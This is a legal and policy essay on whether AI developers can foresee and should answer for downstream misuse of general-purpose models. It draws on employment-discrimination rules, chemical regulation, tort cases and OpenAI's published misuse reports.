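Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, writes that a model's creator cannot guarantee that nobody will use it to do harm, just as the makers of web browsers, calculators and word processors cannot (quoted in Willison, 2024). He expects that if creators were liable, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could build such tools. He would instead have governments regulate high-risk applications in fields such as healthcare and criminal justice.

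*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) compares a toaster with a computer. No one can design a bioweapon with a toaster, but a toaster can do little besides make toast. A computer is useful because it is flexible, and there is no simple and reliable way to remove every harmful use while keeping that flexibility.

Both arguments are about whether developers can prevent harm, not whether they can predict it. The makers of web browsers cannot stop criminals from building fake banking sites, but they expect it and have built in warnings for users. Howard is right that no developer can guarantee harmless use, but a developer might still be able to tell customers which harms are likely.

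The comparison with a word processor is also imperfect, because a word processor does not compose the threatening letter. According to an analysis in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, generative AI makes it harder to distinguish a tool from a seemingly independent actor, since its outputs can differ from what its creator put in and even from what its creator intended. This gives the developer a larger part in the harm than the maker of a word processor would have, but it also makes the harm harder to predict, so the difference doesn't clearly help either side.

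The law has sometimes excused the makers of general tools for misuse they could have predicted. In *Sony v. Universal Studios*, the Supreme Court considered whether the maker of a videocassette recorder was liable when customers copied programmes illegally. The maker could easily have predicted that customers would record programmes. But the Court held that a supplier is not liable for its users' copyright infringement if the technology is capable of substantial lawful use, as Reese explains in an article defending the rule. Reese argues that the rule is less likely to stifle technologies that do more good than harm, and that argument applies however well the maker can forecast.

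*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends this kind of reasoning to AI, comparing it to the internet, electricity, telecommunications and the early railways, whose providers enjoy "significant or near-total protections from tort liability arising from misuse". It argues that providers have these protections because the technologies are so fundamental, and their possible uses and misuses so varied, that tort law is a poor way to govern what users do with them.

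Grimmelmann and Widder, in *Moral and Legal Responsibility for General-Purpose Technologies*, find appeals to a technology's generality intuitive at first but puzzling on reflection. They ask why other uses should override the fact that some uses are harmful. If a company sells something that helps people discriminate, it is not obvious why it should matter that other customers write poems with it. They hold that the appeal to generality is persuasive only under certain conditions.

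One possible answer to their question is that restrictions on a technology affect everyone who uses it. *The Patterns of Digital Deception* (2024) describes a uniform restriction as a tax on desirable uses. Prescription narcotics are an exception because they have so few desirable uses that strict rules on manufacture and distribution cause little collateral damage. The rules might have to be different if narcotics were also an important fuel or fertilizer. By this reasoning, generality would strongly protect a model that writes, translates and programs, but would barely protect a version that someone had fine-tuned only to rank job applicants.

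The general-tool argument is a reason to keep the model on sale, but it does not excuse the developer from studying harmful uses or describing them. A ban would greatly harm the poets and programmers who use the model, whereas a warning to employers about employment gaps would not harm them. The argument is therefore much stronger against bans and heavy damages than against a duty to investigate and warn.

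The argument that makers cannot foresee these risks is weaker when the supplier can watch what customers do. Spier and Van Loo (2025) argue that economics no longer justifies a broad shield against liability for online platforms, partly because platforms can profit from bad actors and partly because they can now use automated monitoring to prevent harm. The point about monitoring also applies reasonably well to an AI developer that serves its model through an API, but hardly to one that has published its model's weights.

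### Counting violations

Sceptics and their critics are often talking about different quantities, and a simple formula helps to separate them:

V = N × Σ(w × p × k)

V is the expected number of violations in a month, and N is the number of requests customers send to the model. The sum runs over the kinds of use. For each kind, w is its share of all requests, p is the violation rate the developer found in tests, and k is the deployer's effect on that rate. If a deployer's product has the same violation rate as the model had in tests, k is 1. If a careless deployer causes ten times as many violations, k is 10. If a deployer's staff catch nine in ten violations before they do any damage, k is 0.1.

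Suppose a model receives 10 million requests a month. In tests, 1 in 10,000 hiring requests led to a violation, compared with 1 in a million other requests. These figures are invented, and k is 1 for all uses other than hiring.

| Hiring's share of requests | k for hiring | Violations from hiring | Violations from other uses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10 | 9.9 | about 20 |
| 20% | 1 | 200 | 8 | 208 |
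| 20% | 10 | 2,000 | 8 | 2,008 |
| 20% | 0.1 | 20 | 8 | 28 |

The model and its test results are the same in every row, but the highest total is about a hundred times the lowest. The developer can measure p before release, for example by running the model on invented résumés. It can estimate w only after release, and only if someone can observe the traffic. Most of what determines k happens inside other companies.

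By the same formula, a use that the developer overlooks can add many violations. Suppose one request in 1,000 comes from a business doing something the developer never considered, and one in 100 of those requests leads to a violation. This would add 100 violations a month, five times the total in the first row. The use might still be too small for anyone to notice in a summary of traffic.

These obstacles make V hard to predict, but a developer can give a useful warning without it. In the example, a hiring request is 100 times as likely as any other to lead to a violation under test conditions, regardless of how many employers use the model, so the developer can report this without knowing w. An employer that screens 10,000 applicants a month could then expect about one violation a month if its k is 1, or ten if its k is 10, and it can judge much better than the developer which value is closer.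 The developer does need w to work out how much to set aside for claims, or to decide which uses to test first.

The sceptics have a strong case that developers cannot predict totals or particular acts. Their case is weaker for obvious applications such as hiring, where a developer could at least predict how often the model tends to go wrong if a customer uses it that way.

### A violation that no single output contains

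The formula treats each violation as the result of one request, but some violations do not result from a single request. Employment discrimination often depends on how a whole group of applicants fared. US federal agencies have assessed this since 1978 with the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which include a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. If one group's pass rate is less than 80 per cent of the most successful group's, agencies generally take this as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the selection procedure works against that group.

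Suppose a résumé screener scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women. One employer sets a cut-off that 600 of the men and 500 of the women pass. The pass rates are 60 and 50 per cent, a ratio of 0.83, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. Another employer receives the same scores but has fewer vacancies, so it sets a stricter cut-off, which 200 men and 120 women pass. The rates are now 20 and 12 per cent, and the ratio of 0.60 is well below the rule's threshold of 0.80.

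The model produced identical marks for both employers, and no mark in the developer's logs was unlawful by itself. To tell which employer met the guideline, the developer would also need to know the cut-off and which applicants were women.

The developer could still predict the general pattern. Suppose the men's and women's marks follow bell curves of the same width, with averages a quarter of a standard deviation apart (the usual measure of how widely marks are spread). A cut-off that passes 60 per cent of the men will pass about 50 per cent of the women. One that passes half the men will pass about 40 per cent of the women, which is right at the four-fifths line, and any stricter cut-off will fall below it. A developer that had found this small difference in tests could warn employers that selective cut-offs would magnify it, without knowing which cut-offs they had chosen.

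An employer does not break the law merely by failing the four-fifths rule. The law firm Hinckley Allen sets out a three-step test in *DOJ and EEOC Shake Up Employment Discrimination Landscape*. The claimant must first show that a practice has a disparate impact. The employer can then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

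Whether the strict cut-off is unlawful therefore depends partly on the job. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the test for any screening device under the Civil Rights Act is whether it measures what the job requires. Burrows also warns that AI systems can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. An employer in that position would find it hard to show that its screener was related to the job, and the developer would find it even harder because it may not know what the job was.

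The guidelines' standing is now in doubt. On 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that they "embrace an unconstitutional reading of Title VII". They stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations after the opinion, according to the legal publisher Mondaq. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has since sent a proposal to rescind them to the White House for review. The government's regulatory agenda projected a final decision in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review, which noted that the EEOC had not yet issued a final rule. The EEOC says its rescission would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. But OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has already removed references to them from its own regulations.

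Employers can still be liable for disparate impact without the guidelines because that liability comes from Title VII itself, as the law firm Constangy points out in *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026). But Executive Order 14281 directs the EEOC to eliminate disparate-impact claims from its enforcement work, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), so rejected applicants may increasingly have to bring such cases themselves.

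Developers face a further difficulty because p is a rate of breaking the law, and the law can change after the tests. A developer that tested its model against the four-fifths rule in 2025 would get the same ratios if it repeated the tests today, but those ratios now mean something different to a federal regulator.

### The foreseeability paradox

Customers benefit from p only if the developer measures it, and the developer may prefer not to. Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that people cannot instinctively predict harmful AI behaviour, and that the parties that could learn to foresee it, given time and resources, currently have the least incentive to try.

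The first half of the paradox arises because judges developed foreseeability from shared experience of how people behave. Most of us can guess that a tired driver may miss a red light, because we have been tired ourselves. Rane argues that AI systems fail in ways this experience does not cover, and that because they imitate common sense well, their flaws are hard to see unless someone looks for them. An ordinary customer's failure to foresee a fault is therefore weak evidence that the developer could not have found it.

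Companies sometimes argue that the person using the AI should have stepped in. Rane cites a lawsuit over a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system. Tesla argued that the driver should have been paying attention, which attributed the crash to k in the formula, but the jury was not convinced.

The second half of the paradox concerns incentives, which depend heavily on the legal rule. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its model marks down applicants with employment gaps. Testing for this fault would cost $1 million, and fixing it completely would cost another $2 million. If the fault exists and the developer doesn't fix it, it will cause $20 million of harm. Testing, and fixing the fault if there is one, would cost $1.6 million on average.

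If liability requires actual knowledge, a developer that does not test pays nothing, so it has a reason not to test. Under strict liability, the same developer would pay $6 million on average, and testing would be cheaper. Under negligence, the result depends on whether a court would decide that a careful company would have run the test. Testing is cheaper if the chance of that is above about 27 per cent. But a claimant may struggle to prove what a test would have found if the developer never ran one, and such difficulties give the developer more reason not to test.

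Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, courts can treat someone who deliberately avoided learning a fact as if they had known it. But the doctrine is less useful against a developer that never considered that its model might be used in hiring than against one that already suspected a problem.

Some developers fail to investigate how their work is used for reasons other than avoiding liability. Widder and Nafus (2023), in *Dislocated accountabilities in the “AI supply chain”*, interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, open-source projects and universities. The engineers often regarded the questions in responsible-AI guidelines as outside their power or responsibility. In their field, many people handle software modules before they become a product. So few interviews cannot show how common this attitude is, but they suggest that changing the liability rule might not be enough to make engineers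 investigate uses they consider someone else's business.

Rane proposes that regulators require tests, evaluations and simulations before an AI system reaches consumers, and that companies be made to publish the results. Developers could then no longer gain by staying ignorant. Courts would use the published information to decide how responsibly each party had acted, given what it could foresee. They would also presume, among other things, that AI behaviour is less predictable than human behaviour and that AI should not be used where its decisions could well harm people.

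A developer could rebut these presumptions by publishing a full analysis of how its model behaves, with data and code that outsiders can check. It could also show that independent testers had tried the model on a representative sample of its actual uses. Rane adds a review process for new uses of a model that has already passed its tests.

The sceptics' objection applies to Rane's requirement for a representative sample. To draw such a sample, testers must know the actual uses and how common each one is; that is, they must know w. This is feasible for a self-driving car or a hiring tool, the two cases to which Rane applies the framework, because each has one main use. The developer of a general-purpose model could make a fair attempt if it served every customer through its own API. If it sold through a reseller that kept the traffic private, or published the model's weights, it would depend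 on downstream businesses to report how they were using the model.

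## How chemical law handles uses the supplier cannot see

Chemical manufacturers had to deal with uses they could not see long before AI developers did. A solvent manufacturer may sell to distributors, who resell the solvent to paint makers, garages and laboratories that the manufacturer has never heard of. Some chemical laws therefore require customers to report how they use a substance, and others let a regulator decide which uses to expect. Courts have also had to decide what a supplier owes to people hurt by a use it never intended.

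### Reporting uses up the supply chain

The EU's main chemicals law, a 2006 regulation known as REACH, requires companies that make or import at least a tonne of a substance a year to register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). The registration lists the substance's "identified uses". A use counts as identified if a business in the supply chain intends it, or if an immediate customer has described it to the supplier in writing. The supplier therefore lists the uses it has in mind and those it hears about, and does not have to imagine others.

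At ten tonnes a year, the company must also assess the substance's safety. If the substance is hazardous, the company writes an exposure scenario for each identified use, setting out the conditions that keep people and the environment safe, such as a closed machine, an extractor fan or a limit on working hours. Business customers receive the scenarios with the safety data sheet, a standard 16-section document that is the closest equivalent to a model card for chemicals. The sheet's first section lists the identified uses and any uses the supplier advises against.

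Suppose the maker of a solvent lists two uses, cleaning metal parts in a closed machine and thinning paint in a ventilated booth. A furniture restorer wants to brush the solvent onto old varnish in an ordinary workshop, which neither listed use covers. The restorer can describe this use to its supplier in enough detail for an exposure scenario. If the supplier is a distributor, it must pass the information up the supply chain, according to the regulation's text in reachonline.eu's *Title V*. The maker then assesses the use and adds it to the list if it finds safe conditions. If the maker can't support the use for health or environmental reasons, it must give the restorer and ECHA its reasons in writing, and the use becomes one it advises against.

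The restorer could instead do its own assessment of the use. *Downstream Users*, guidance from Ireland's Health and Safety Authority, mentions customers who want to keep their use confidential. A customer that takes this route has 12 months from receiving the sheet to complete a safety report. It does not have to send the report to ECHA, but it must tell ECHA about the use. *Title V Downstream Users* (2011), a British archive copy of the regulation, requires this before the use starts or continues. According to reachonline.eu, the notice names the customer, the substance and the supplier, and gives "a brief general description" of the use and its conditions. The regulator can therefore learn of a use that the supplier knows nothing about.

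A customer must tell its supplier if it discovers a new hazard or finds that the recommended precautions may be inadequate. When a supplier learns of a new hazard, it must send a revised safety data sheet to every business it has supplied in the past 12 months.

Under REACH, anyone who wants to depart from the supplier's listed conditions must ask for an assessment or carry one out, so the supplier does not have to foresee unlisted uses. If AI law worked this way, the developer of the model behind the résumé screener might list summarising applications as an identified use and advise against ranking applicants. The software firm would then have to ask the developer to assess ranking, or do its own tests and report to a regulator. But such a small firm might not know how to run the tests, or even realise that its product fell outside the list.

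### What inspectors found

National inspectors have checked European safety data sheets several times, in joint projects run through ECHA's enforcement forum.

| Project | What inspectors checked | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| First, reported in 2011 | Registration and data sheets | Sheets missing or incomplete at 11% of companies; 17% of sheets in the wrong language or lacking the right headings |
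| Second, 2011–12 | 1,181 companies and 4,500 sheets | 3% of companies without sheets on site; 52% of sheets deficient; 12% of companies with deficient precautions |
| Fifth, reported in 2018 | Sheets with exposure scenarios, and the precautions companies took | 18% of companies in breach of at least one duty |
| Latest, announced in 2024 | More than 2,500 sheets in 28 countries | 35% of sheets non-compliant |

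Companies are much more likely to receive a safety data sheet than to receive a correct one. After the first REACH enforcement project, ECHA concluded that the quality of the sheets "definitely needs to be improved". In the second, almost every company had the sheets on site, according to *Final report of the second REACH enforcement project published*. But Suleiman (2019) reports in *Learning from enforcement on the supply chain and extended Safety Data Sheet* that about half the sheets had deficiencies. Inspectors had checked five sections, including those that name the identified uses and describe protective measures.

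The figures suggest that sheets have improved since then, and ECHA concluded the same in a 2024 announcement, reproduced in Textination's *ECHA* (2024). How much they improved is uncertain because the projects checked different things. The latest, for example, concentrated on requirements the EU introduced in 2023. ECHA's *Forum REF-5 Project Report* (2018), on the fifth project, also warns that the results may not represent the whole market because inspectors chose companies and substances relevant to the project.

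It is harder to tell whether the sheets guide the people who receive them. The closest evidence is that 12 per cent of companies in the second project had deficient precautions. The share of deficient sheets was far higher, so many companies seem to have taken adequate precautions despite receiving a poor sheet. They may have known what to do from experience or from workplace safety rules. The table has no figures on injuries and does not compare companies that received a good sheet with companies that did not.

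Penalties in the fifth project were mild. Inspectors reported 296 infringements and took 665 enforcement measures, according to ECHA's *Enforcement project calls for improved safety information to protect workers*. Of these measures, 69 per cent were verbal or written advice and 4 per cent, or about 27, were fines.

### New uses and forbidden purposes

In the United States, the regulator does more of the predicting. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it makes or imports a new chemical. The EPA then assesses the chemical under its "conditions of use", which the Act has defined since 2016 as the "intended, known, or reasonably foreseen" circumstances in which people make, process, distribute, use or dispose of it.

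A known use is one that people have already adopted, even if the maker never promoted it. A reasonably foreseen use may not exist yet. Under the definition, the EPA determines the conditions of use, so a maker cannot limit the assessment by claiming that it thought of only one use.

The EPA can also declare by rule that a use of a chemical is a "significant new use". It considers, among other things, how much of the chemical the use would involve and how far it would change people's exposure. Anyone who wants to begin such a use must notify the agency at least 90 days in advance and wait for its decision. Suppose a chemical is safe inside sealed industrial equipment. The EPA could declare any use in a household spray to be a significant new use. It would only need to recognise that a spray would expose people far more than sealed equipment does, without having to predict that anyone will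 make one.

A company that sells the chemical on must also generally notify the EPA, unless it can show that its customer knows about the rule or cannot carry out the new use. If the supplier later learns that a customer has begun the new use without notifying the agency, it must stop supplying that customer and submit a notice. It can avoid both steps by promptly alerting the customer and the EPA and getting the customer's written assurance that it will not engage in the use. Because the supplier must act on what it learns but does not have to investigate, it has some reason not to ask, as it would under liability rules that depend on actual knowledge.

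The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, deals with buyers who may lie about their purpose. It treats any toxic chemical, or any ingredient for making one, as a chemical weapon unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity are consistent with that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine and research. Because this definition, known as the general purpose criterion, depends on intention, it covers chemicals that nobody had invented when governments agreed to it. It also covers familiar chemicals such as chlorine, which disinfects drinking water. Chlorine is not on any of the Convention's lists, but it is a chemical weapon if someone intends to poison people with it.

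Inspectors cannot observe intentions, so the Convention adds rules about things they can observe. It groups chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by the danger they pose and by how much lawful industry needs them. Governments declare the plants that handle listed chemicals above certain quantities, and international inspectors compare the declarations with what they find on site. The third list covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk. Before a company exports one of these to a country outside the Convention, that country's government must provide an end-use certificate. In it, the government states the final users, the uses and the quantities, and promises that nobody will use the chemical for a prohibited purpose or transfer it again.

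A dishonest government could sign a false certificate, but the exporter would still have a named user and a stated use, and would have reason to refuse an order much larger than that use requires. Developers' acceptable-use policies, like the general purpose criterion, forbid purposes that the supplier cannot see, but developers usually receive no such certificate.

### Fertiliser and the World Trade Center

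American courts have been much less willing than regulators to hold chemical companies liable for uses they cannot see. After the 1995 bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City, victims sued ICI, which they said had made the ammonium nitrate fertiliser in the bomb. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Oklahoma dismissed their claims in *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives USA, Inc.* (1996).

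Under Oklahoma law, another person's act relieves a supplier of liability if it was independent of the supplier's conduct, enough by itself to cause the harm and not reasonably foreseeable. The victims alleged that two employees of ICI or its group had helped to run a trade symposium in the early 1970s, where a speaker asked how far malicious people could cause large explosions with fertiliser. The judge accepted that ICI could have foreseen that criminals might try to use its product in a bomb somewhere in the United States, but said this was "not the level of foreseeability" that would let the case continue. The usual buyer was a farmer, the seller was a farm cooperative in Kansas, and nothing suggested that terrorists typically bought the product.

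The judge's question about the typical buyer makes it hard for victims to win, because a company can be nearly certain that some customer will commit a crime and still have no reason to suspect the typical one.

An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 1998. The Third Circuit followed its reasoning in *Port Authority of New York and New Jersey v. Arcadian Corp* (1999), a case about the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, which killed six people. The Port Authority, which owned the building, sued three fertiliser companies, arguing that they had received ample warning. Decades earlier, ammonium nitrate had exploded accidentally in Texas, killing 468 people, and anti-war protesters had used it to bomb a university building in Wisconsin. Britain and Ireland had regulated the make-up of such fertilisers after terrorist attacks in the early 1970s. A process for making ammonium nitrate non-detonable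 had been off patent since 1985.

The Third Circuit held that the companies had no duty to prevent the bombing. Their products weren't dangerous in themselves and became so only after the terrorists altered them, when the makers no longer had any control. New Jersey law can hold a manufacturer responsible for "objectively foreseeable" misuse, meaning misuse that a reasonable company would anticipate from the industry's general experience. The court considered a few incidents over 50 years too little experience to meet that test. It added that a company's own knowledge of earlier bombs was irrelevant, because it showed only what the company had subjectively foreseen.

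New York law was even less favorable to the Port Authority, which would have lost even if the misuse had been foreseeable. The court cited a case in which someone had put cyanide in Tylenol capsules in a shop. The manufacturer had no duty to make the product tamper-proof, even though someone had tampered with Tylenol in the same way four years earlier.

These rulings do not show that fertiliser bombs were unforeseeable. If the Port Authority's account was right, European governments had predicted them well enough to change the product. The Third Circuit called duty a question of "fairness and public policy", in which foreseeability is important but not decisive, and left any wider duty to the legislature.

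Judge Hoeveler agreed with the result but wrote separately that both rulings rested on the lack of foreseeability, which he called "a slender and temporal reed". Experience and a failure to use available safeguards might, in time, create new duties for manufacturers. The same could happen to AI developers, because each new report of a misuse will make it harder for them to call that misuse unforeseeable.

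### Sodium nitrite sold by Amazon

Repeated reports of misuse are central to a more recent series of lawsuits. Laboratories and meat processors use sodium nitrite, but some people have bought it on Amazon and died by suicide using it. Halverson (2026) reported in *The Seattle Times* that relatives have filed at least ten lawsuits since 2022 over deaths in 28 families. The Washington Supreme Court unanimously allowed two of these lawsuits, over four deaths, to proceed in *Scott v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2026).

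The families alleged that Amazon had known about the danger for years. They said bereaved parents had contacted its customer service as early as 2018, and that one supplier had withdrawn the product from Amazon after the US Food and Drug Administration sent a letter in March 2021. Three of the four purchases came before that letter. The families also alleged that the concentrated form Amazon sold had no legitimate household use, that Amazon's website recommended other products that could assist a suicide, and that the company deleted reviews in which relatives described what had happened.

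A lower court had dismissed the claims under a 1930 rule that a suicide generally broke the legal link between a defendant's carelessness and the death. The Supreme Court held on 19 February 2026 that suicide does not automatically break that link. Amazon has a duty to take reasonable care to avoid the foreseeable consequences of selling the chemical, and a jury must decide whether these deaths were among them.

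Amazon objected that there is no principled way to say how often people must misuse a product before a retailer has to stop selling it. If one report were enough, it argued, shops might have to withdraw many useful goods. The court replied that Amazon was exaggerating the effect of a preliminary ruling and could still raise its defences later. It did not say how many reports would be enough. An AI developer could make the same objection with some force, because any popular model will attract reports of misuse.

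Two of the separate opinions suggest a partial answer. Justice González considered a seller at least negligent if it knows vulnerable people are misusing a dangerous product in this way and sells it without taking reasonable steps to prevent the misuse. Justice Mungia would also require the seller to warn buyers. On this view, a seller that receives reports of misuse must first take precautions, which may be much less drastic than ending all sales. One example is limiting sales to adults or businesses, which the families complained Amazon never did.

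The fertiliser makers had heard of a few attacks over several decades, and nearly all their final customers were farmers. If the families are right, Amazon had received repeated reports of the same misuse and was selling to households that had no ordinary need for the product. Amazon also dealt with buyers directly and could see what they looked at. EPIC's *Washington Supreme Court Allows “Suicide Kit” Lawsuit Against Amazon to Proceed* (2026) describes the privacy group's brief in the case, which argued that Amazon's extensive tracking of customers contradicted its claim that it could not know whether vulnerable people were viewing such products.

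These differences may not fully explain the results, because the cases arose under different states' laws. The families also still have to prove their allegations. Courthouse News Service's *Washington justices revive sodium nitrite suicide suit against Amazon* (2026) reports that the ruling allows a similar case before a federal appeals court to proceed. The ruling also shows how much the area of law matters, since Cox escaped liability despite receiving a huge number of piracy notices, while Amazon may have to explain to a jury why it did not act on far fewer reports of deaths.

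### Warning through an intermediary

A supplier that can't reach the final user may be able to rely on its direct customer to pass on a warning. The Port Authority claimed that the fertiliser makers should have told distributors to check that buyers had lawful purposes. The Third Circuit found no precedent for such a duty and doubted that warning distributors would have stopped determined terrorists.

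Warnings are more useful to people who want to avoid injury. William Webb worked for a pipe supplier in the 1970s and handled asbestos cement pipes that left a dusty residue. Nobody told him the dust could cause cancer, and in 2011 doctors diagnosed him with mesothelioma, a fatal cancer. Special Electric had arranged sales of crocidolite, the most toxic form of asbestos, to the pipes' manufacturer, Johns-Manville. Special Electric argued that it did not need to warn a company that knew so much about asbestos.

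In *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc.* (2016), the California Supreme Court set out when a supplier may leave warnings to an intermediary. The supplier must prove that it gave its immediate customer an adequate warning, or knew that the customer was aware, or should have been aware, of the specific danger. It must also prove that it actually and reasonably relied on the customer to warn people further down the supply chain.

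Whether a supplier can reasonably rely on its customer to warn users depends on how grave the danger is, how likely the customer is to pass on the warning and whether the supplier could feasibly warn users itself. The court noted that a manufacturer may have a commercial reason to withhold a warning that would make its product less attractive. A supplier may usually assume that others will do their legal duty, unless it knows of facts suggesting a substantial risk that the warning will not reach users.

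Special Electric lost. The evidence conflicted on whether it had consistently provided warnings. Johns-Manville knew the dangers of asbestos in general, but there was no evidence that it knew how much more dangerous crocidolite was, and at least one Special Electric salesman had told customers that crocidolite was safer. There was also no evidence that Special Electric had actually relied on Johns-Manville to warn users. The jury had assigned 18 per cent of the fault to Special Electric, 49 per cent to Johns-Manville and the rest to others.

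The distinction between general and specific knowledge also applies well to AI. The résumé firm may know that language models can be biased without knowing that this one marks down applicants with gaps in employment, and it would not learn this from a general warning about bias. The firm might also prefer not to tell the clinics about the fault, since the clinics might then buy a competitor's screener. *Webb* is a California decision about physical injury, so it does not settle what a developer owes to a rejected job applicant, but a court or legislature could borrow its reasoning.

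California is more lenient towards suppliers of harmless raw materials. In an earlier case about silicone in breast implants, a state appeals court found that a supplier owes no duty to users of the finished product if the material is not inherently dangerous, the supplier sells it in bulk to a sophisticated buyer, manufacturing changes it substantially, and the supplier has only a limited role in creating the product. Otherwise, according to a legal summary that the *Webb* court quoted, suppliers would have to learn about "a multitude of different end-products".

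Developers of general-purpose models could say the same. But the developer in the résumé case would have trouble with two of the conditions, because the firm may know little about how the model fails, and a page of instructions hardly changes it. (The separate question of when a model counts as a defective component came up in the lawsuit against Google and Character Technologies.)

Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye, joined by Justice Chin, agreed that Special Electric should lose but thought the majority too generous to suppliers. She objected to excusing a supplier from warning a direct customer merely because the customer should have known of a danger, since giving that warning is such a small burden. She also questioned the majority's assumption that makers of raw materials cannot identify the final users. She wrote that advances in information technology may let them learn how people use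 their products and warn those at risk. Her point is even stronger for a developer that runs the product on its own computers and communicates with its customers over the internet.

### Where the comparison with chemicals fails

A solvent is equally flammable in every customer's workshop, so its maker can test it once and each customer can concentrate on its own conditions, such as ventilation. But a model's faults may change when a customer writes new instructions, connects the model to a database or fine-tunes it. To be safe, the software firm would have to test the screener again rather than rely on the developer's test results and check only its own working conditions.

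*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) argues that the original developers are unlikely to be able to predict the risks of every possible modification, and that the businesses modifying the models may lack the information or access to find the risks they have created. Some of these businesses increase the danger by accident, for example by improving abilities that serve a legitimate purpose but also have harmful applications. Williams and colleagues expect that rules will have to make the original developers guard against risky modifications. They would regulate the businesses that modify models only where those businesses could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

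Customers also alter chemicals, which is partly why the Third Circuit excused the fertiliser makers. But a chemist needs materials and equipment each time they make a new substance. Once someone has removed the safeguards from a published model, others can copy the altered version for almost nothing.

Easy copying also undermines rules based on quantity. REACH and the Chemical Weapons Convention both use weight to decide which businesses deserve attention, which makes sense for chemicals because larger amounts can generally expose more people. But a model's size does not show how many people it will affect. One small firm with a downloaded copy could score a million job applicants. A threshold based on the number of requests or people affected would make more sense, but only the firm would know that number.

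The comparison with chemicals understates what a developer can learn when people use its model through its own API. Fertiliser makers lose control of their product when they sell it, but an API developer is closer to Amazon's position. A rule like the EPA's, which makes suppliers act when they learn of an unreported new use, would be practical for such a developer, though it would not reveal the clinics' cut-off. A developer that supplies its model through a reseller is more like a chemical maker that sells through distributors, and it would help to require resellers to pass information up the supply chain. A developer that publishes its weights has no more control than the fertiliser makers had and, unlike them, cannot stop supply by closing a factory.

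A dose of solvent that damages the liver in Ireland will also damage it in Ohio, so a manufacturer can recommend the same gloves and fans in both places. But whether a hiring tool breaks the law depends on local rules, the job and the other applicants. A developer could describe conditions that make unfair results less likely, but it could not promise that following them would satisfy the law everywhere.

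Despite these differences, AI law could borrow the way chemical law treats unlisted uses. A developer could state the uses and conditions it has tested, and customers that wanted to go beyond them would have to report the new use or assess it themselves. Nobody would need to list every use in advance, but the developer would depend on customers to recognise and admit that they had gone beyond the tested conditions. Small customers would be the hardest to include. REACH exempts businesses that use less than a tonne of a substance a year from writing the full assessment, although they must report that they are relying on the exemption. Small AI businesses such as the résumé firm would probably ask for similar relief.

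## What developers predicted and what people did with the models

Developers have publicly described both the misuse they feared from new models and the misuse they later found, so readers can compare the two. In June 2020, OpenAI gave outside programmers access to GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, through an API. The company had been studying the misuse of language models since 2018, especially influence operations, in which a government or political group secretly tries to sway public opinion. It therefore designed its rules and detection systems mainly to catch misleading political content, and also malware after it released a code-writing model called Codex.

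OpenAI reported in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that it had stopped hundreds of people and groups from misusing GPT-3, for a much wider range of purposes than disinformation. Its early risk assessments had focused less on some of these misuses, such as spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

OpenAI admitted that it had failed to anticipate some kinds of misuse and had underestimated how common others would be. The first mistake leaves uses off a developer's list, while the second is an error in estimating how common each listed use will be, which was w in the formula for counting violations. The difference could matter in a negligence case, because a company that had thought of medical spam could hardly call it unforeseeable, even if it had expected it to be rare.

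OpenAI also misjudged how people would misuse GPT-3, though it had foreseen the right kind of harm. In earlier influence operations, people had written long misleading articles by hand, so OpenAI limited the length of GPT-3's answers. When it allowed a few customers longer answers, it found that the limits had little effect on how often people broke its rules. It came to believe that short posts drawing attention to misleading content could be the greater risk.

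### The GPT-4 forecast

By the time OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it was worried about many more risks. It described them in a system card, which is like a model card but also covers the safeguards around the model. The *GPT-4 System Card*, also part of the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), lists 12 risks, including false statements, disinformation, weapons, privacy, cybersecurity and economic effects. More than 50 outside experts helped test GPT-4. OpenAI warned that it had recruited mostly highly educated people with ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that its choice of testers probably favoured risks that already concerned academics and AI companies.

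Three years later, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) described seven operations whose accounts the company had banned. Four were covert influence campaigns, two were scams, and one seemed to be an attempt by people in China to cultivate American officials and analysts by posing as a consulting firm.

The influence campaigns largely matched OpenAI's prediction that GPT-4 would write realistic news articles, tweets and emails for people who wanted to mislead. In one campaign, people in several countries generated short articles for Facebook pages that posed as Argentine news outlets, along with comments defending an alleged Russian cult leader who had been arrested in Argentina. Some of the comments appeared under *Rolling Stone Argentina*'s posts about music. Although OpenAI had predicted this kind of content, nobody could have expected it to predict whom the comments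 would defend.

The quality of the text mattered less than OpenAI's forecast had implied. An account linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network on Telegram and X, generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them posted by different accounts. The most popular got more than 150,000 views from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular got 57 views from an account with 827. OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably explained the difference. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two more campaigns that attracted almost no attention, even though one had produced comic strips about electricity auctions.

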